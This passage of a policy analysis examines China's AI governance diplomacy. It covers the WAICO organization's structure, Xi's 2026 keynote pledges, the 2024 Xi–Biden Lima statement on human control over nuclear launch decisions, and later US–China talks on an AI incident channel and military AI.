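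According to Magliveras, WAICO is meant to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, support training, encourage open-source projects, and coordinate countries' strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists would let it inspect a developer, license a model or punish a member. The agreement also restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so the 2023 sentence on military use falls outside its work.

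A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of the membership attends. With 38 full members, 26 would be enough for a meeting and 18 votes could carry a decision, less than half the membership. China has no veto under these rules, but it hosts the headquarters and is by far the strongest AI power among the members.

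Members pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies and individuals can also donate if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's aims. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO will one day write binding rules, which the UN would find hard to ignore. Blablová expects less and sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks Chinese standards are more likely to spread through the models and equipment those countries adopt than through documents.

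### The keynote of 17 July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person. The presidents and prime ministers on the programme came from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. This time he devoted a whole speech to AI, and he made three pledges to developing countries for the next five years. China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It would set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the BRICS countries. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

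The training offer is small, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. By comparison, Xi had promised 100,000 places in green development by 2030 at the Belt and Road Forum in 2023. The weather system is more specific than anything in the 2023 text, and outsiders will be able to count the countries that receive it.

Xi went further on safety than he had at the forum. He called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws and warning systems to keep AI "always under human control". The 2023 text had assigned human control to developers, and Xi now assigned it to governments too. He still did not say what losing control would look like or who would judge that it was close. In the same passage he objected to stretching national security too far in AI, so he paired the safety warning with a complaint about American restrictions, as in 2023.

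Xi also praised open source, which the initiative had already favoured. By 2026, open source suited Chinese companies commercially. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told CEIAS that China wants freely downloadable models to become the world's default, which would take customers and pricing power from American firms. She doubts this will earn Chinese developers much money, since nobody can charge a high price for a model that others can run themselves.

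### What Xi told the Politburo about other countries

At the April 2025 study session, Xi repeated the initiative's calls for helping poorer countries and for a global framework. He also called AI an "international public good", a phrase that is not in the 2023 text. The summary of the session does not mention sovereignty, exclusive groups, a UN institution, human control or military AI.

Xi also told the Politburo to promote the alignment of countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Li Qiang proposed WAICO three months later, and its founding agreement now includes the same three items among the organization's functions. WAICO therefore follows the 2025 instruction more closely than the 2023 text, which envisioned an institution under the UN.

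On chips, China used the initiative to ask other governments to stop disrupting the supply of AI technology, while at the study session Xi told officials to make China self-reliant. He was evidently planning for the supply restrictions to continue.

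## The November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). China's 2023 initiative had called only for human control of AI in general.

### From Woodside to Lima

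The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

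Xi and Biden met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). They announced no agreement, and there was no second round before the Lima meeting.

In July 2024 China suspended its arms control consultations with Washington in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). A statement about AI may have suited Xi because it addressed nuclear weapons without raising the question of how many China should have.

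Biden had two months left in office and wanted to secure the gains he had made with Xi. Xi used part of the 90-minute meeting to criticise American export controls on advanced technology.

### The two governments' accounts

The White House put the sentence on nuclear weapons in a paragraph about AI but did not mention AI in that sentence. Chinese officials also left AI out of the sentence in their full readout, available in English from China's Ministry of Commerce as *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024). The words "instead of AI" appear only in a two-sentence Xinhua news item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

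| Subject | White House | Full Chinese readout | Xinhua's short item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same words | The same, with "instead of AI" added |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Risks of AI | Address the risks and improve AI safety | Not among the agreed points | Not mentioned |
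| Cooperation on AI | Improve it | Enhance it | Enhance it |

The extra words in the Xinhua item make little difference because the surrounding text in the other two accounts is about AI. More importantly, both governments published the same ten or so words on nuclear weapons. Diplomats almost certainly agreed on the sentence in advance, and neither side can easily deny it.

According to the White House, the two leaders also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. China had asked all countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" in its 2023 initiative, but the American account applies the idea to the United States and China themselves. As in the initiative, the wording implies that development will continue.

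Oddly, China left its own phrase out of the readout. But in October 2026 CCTV listed prudent and responsible military AI among the things the two presidents had confirmed in Lima, so China did not reject the point. The sentence on military AI is therefore also reasonably well supported, though China was slower to publicise it abroad.

### What Xi and Biden agreed to

The Chinese and US governments each published their own account of the position Xi and Biden shared, but the two leaders did not sign anything. This creates a political commitment but not a legal one. The governments did not define human control, set up a way to check each other's compliance, or say what would happen if one side broke the commitment.

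The word "maintain" implies that people already controlled the decision in both countries, so neither had to change anything. The sentence also does not specify which person must be in control. A president who authorized a general in advance to use nuclear weapons could still say that a human had decided.

Checking compliance with the agreement would be much harder than counting missiles. Satellites can photograph a silo, but they cannot show what software a command centre uses or how much an officer relies on it. An inspector would need access to some of each country's most secret systems.

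### The launch decision and the information behind it

Before a leader decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, sensors have to detect a possible attack, analysts have to judge what the other side is doing, and planners have to prepare a list of targets. AI could do part of each step while a person still gives the order.

An American case from outside the nuclear field shows the danger. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had prepared to intercept a merchant ship because of an intelligence report about its cargo. In CCTV's retelling, the report wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear material. Just before the forces acted, officers rechecked the report and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. People were in charge throughout, but they nearly acted on the chatbot's mistake. CCTV had an interest in making the American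 military look reckless, but the story came from CNN.

The officers in that case had time for a second look, but a leader who receives a missile warning may have only minutes. Suppose warning software checks for an attack once an hour and is wrong once in 10,000 checks. It will raise a false alarm about once a year, while a real attack may never come. Almost every alarm would then be false, yet a leader who knows the system is right 99.99% of the time might well believe the alarm. If the leader ordered a launch, this would satisfy the Lima sentence, since a human had made the decision.

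The 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France went further, at least on paper. It covered actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out, which would include much of the work of warning and analysis. Washington had asked China to match that commitment, but China accepted a narrower one in Lima.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving AI in the earlier stages, because software that compares data from several sensors could prevent a false alarm by catching an error that a tired officer would miss. Banning all AI from warning systems might make them worse. But a government that wants this benefit needs rules for testing the software and for how officers should treat its output, and Xi and Biden did not agree on any.

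These earlier stages are also becoming more important. The Pentagon says that China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch its missiles when warned of an attack, before the enemy's weapons arrive. CCTV reported that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy in early 2026 for an "AI-first" force, which would speed up the use of AI in intelligence analysis and combat systems.

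### Was it a useful first step?

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in Lima that the agreement was an important first step by two nuclear powers towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, NHPR reported.

There is a good case for his view. After refusing for months to discuss nuclear arms, China publicly accepted that one use of AI should be off limits. Later negotiators could start from a sentence that both governments had published. Chinese officers or engineers who wanted to automate more of the nuclear system would have to explain why this did not contradict Xi. CCTV still listed the statement as an agreed point almost two years later, when a different American president was in office.

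The case against the statement is that it stopped nobody from doing anything they wanted to do. Few leaders in Xi's position would want a machine to make the most important decision they could ever face, so the promise was easy to make. It also doesn't cover the uses of AI that the two militaries are more likely to adopt.

Both sides have a point, but the sceptics are closer to the truth about what the agreement has done so far, because it set a minimum standard that neither country seemed likely to break. It would be much more valuable if further steps followed, but over the next two years Washington and Beijing made more progress on civilian AI than on nuclear command.

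### Talks with Trump in 2025 and 2026

Xi met Donald Trump in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting of Trump's second term. They mainly discussed trade. According to the Chinese readout, Xi listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation, along with fighting telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. He did not raise the Lima statement.

AI became a separate subject in May 2026, when Trump visited China and he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on it. Little seems to have happened for some months. In late July, a foreign ministry spokesperson was still saying that China was willing to carry out the agreement, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

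The next proposal came from the United States on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, which probably made an agreement easier, since China had tied AI governance to the chip dispute since 2023.

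Xi went to Washington a few days later. After three days of meetings, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and planned its next round for November. Analysts told CBS that there had been no major breakthrough but working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, now head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the incident channel to be already running.

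Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, compared the idea to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. CCTV pointed out that this was an encrypted telegraph line, which Moscow and Washington opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly they communicated. A hotline gives a government a quick way to explain that something was an accident, though it does not limit anyone's weapons. If an AI system caused a frightening incident, a hotline could matter more than the Lima agreement.

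The two governments listed military crisis communications separately from the AI channel. American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. China's defence ministry spokesperson said the officers had talked about avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua, and did not mention AI.

In Washington, Xi again asked for AI to stay under human control. He also told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, according to China's readout, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump was resisting curbs on the technology at the time.

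### 19 November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Xi met Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin together, held talks with Trump alone, and hosted and chaired the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Each gave him a chance to speak about AI or nuclear weapons.

The three presidents repeated in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but gave no date for it. Neither of the nuclear commitments that Renshaw and Hunnicutt report concerns AI. Russia has not joined the Lima statement, so the declaration would have been an obvious place to extend it to the world's three biggest nuclear powers. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but wanted "much more than rhetoric".

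In the talks with Trump, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers all AI, but much vaguer. Xi had used almost the same words at the World AI Conference in July. The Chinese-language readout adds that Trump offered more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Neither version mentions military AI.

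The next day Bessent gave a different account, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If he was right, the agreement covered much more than nuclear weapons.

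It is hard to tell what the agreement would cover, even from Bessent's words. A rule on "any" military decision would cover even a single drone choosing a target, while a rule on "major" actions would not, and Bessent did not say what counts as major. He also said that no major operation should be *launched* without a person being involved, which could be read as allowing a commander to order an attack and leave the rest to autonomous weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since it includes someone who only watches a screen.

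China has not confirmed Bessent's account in its readouts of the meeting. The subject does not appear in the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published two days later, noted in its headline that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

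Bessent may have treated Chinese politeness as agreement in November, as American officials apparently did in a smaller disagreement in September. The White House said then that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". When a reporter asked about this, China's foreign ministry spokesperson replied only that China respected the American wording, according to CCTV. Xi has continued to say "artificial intelligence".

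His account is still plausible. Xi did ask for human control over AI that day, and a Chinese reader could take "always" to include war. China also left military AI out of its Lima readout but acknowledged the point later. But the evidence is much weaker than for the sentence on nuclear weapons, which both governments published at once. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the wider agreement in writing.

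Xi's message to the APEC leaders was mainly about the region's economy. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2026* (2026), from China's Foreign Ministry, summarizes the meeting and says that Xi set out proposals for an Asia-Pacific community. The leaders' joint document covers "emerging technologies" along with free trade, transport links, the digital economy and sustainable growth. The spokesperson did not mention the dangers of AI or human control over it. Xi raised safety with Trump, the only other leader whose country builds the most advanced models, but he treated technology as a means of growth when addressing the wider group, at least in this summary.

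### Nuclear and military AI at the study sessions

The published summaries of the 2018 and 2025 study sessions on AI include nothing about nuclear weapons or military AI. This is weak evidence about Xi's priorities, because the Politburo deals with defence at other sessions and the party would probably not publish instructions on nuclear command. Xi's call at the July 2026 defence session for more unmanned intelligent technology does not break his Lima promise, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.
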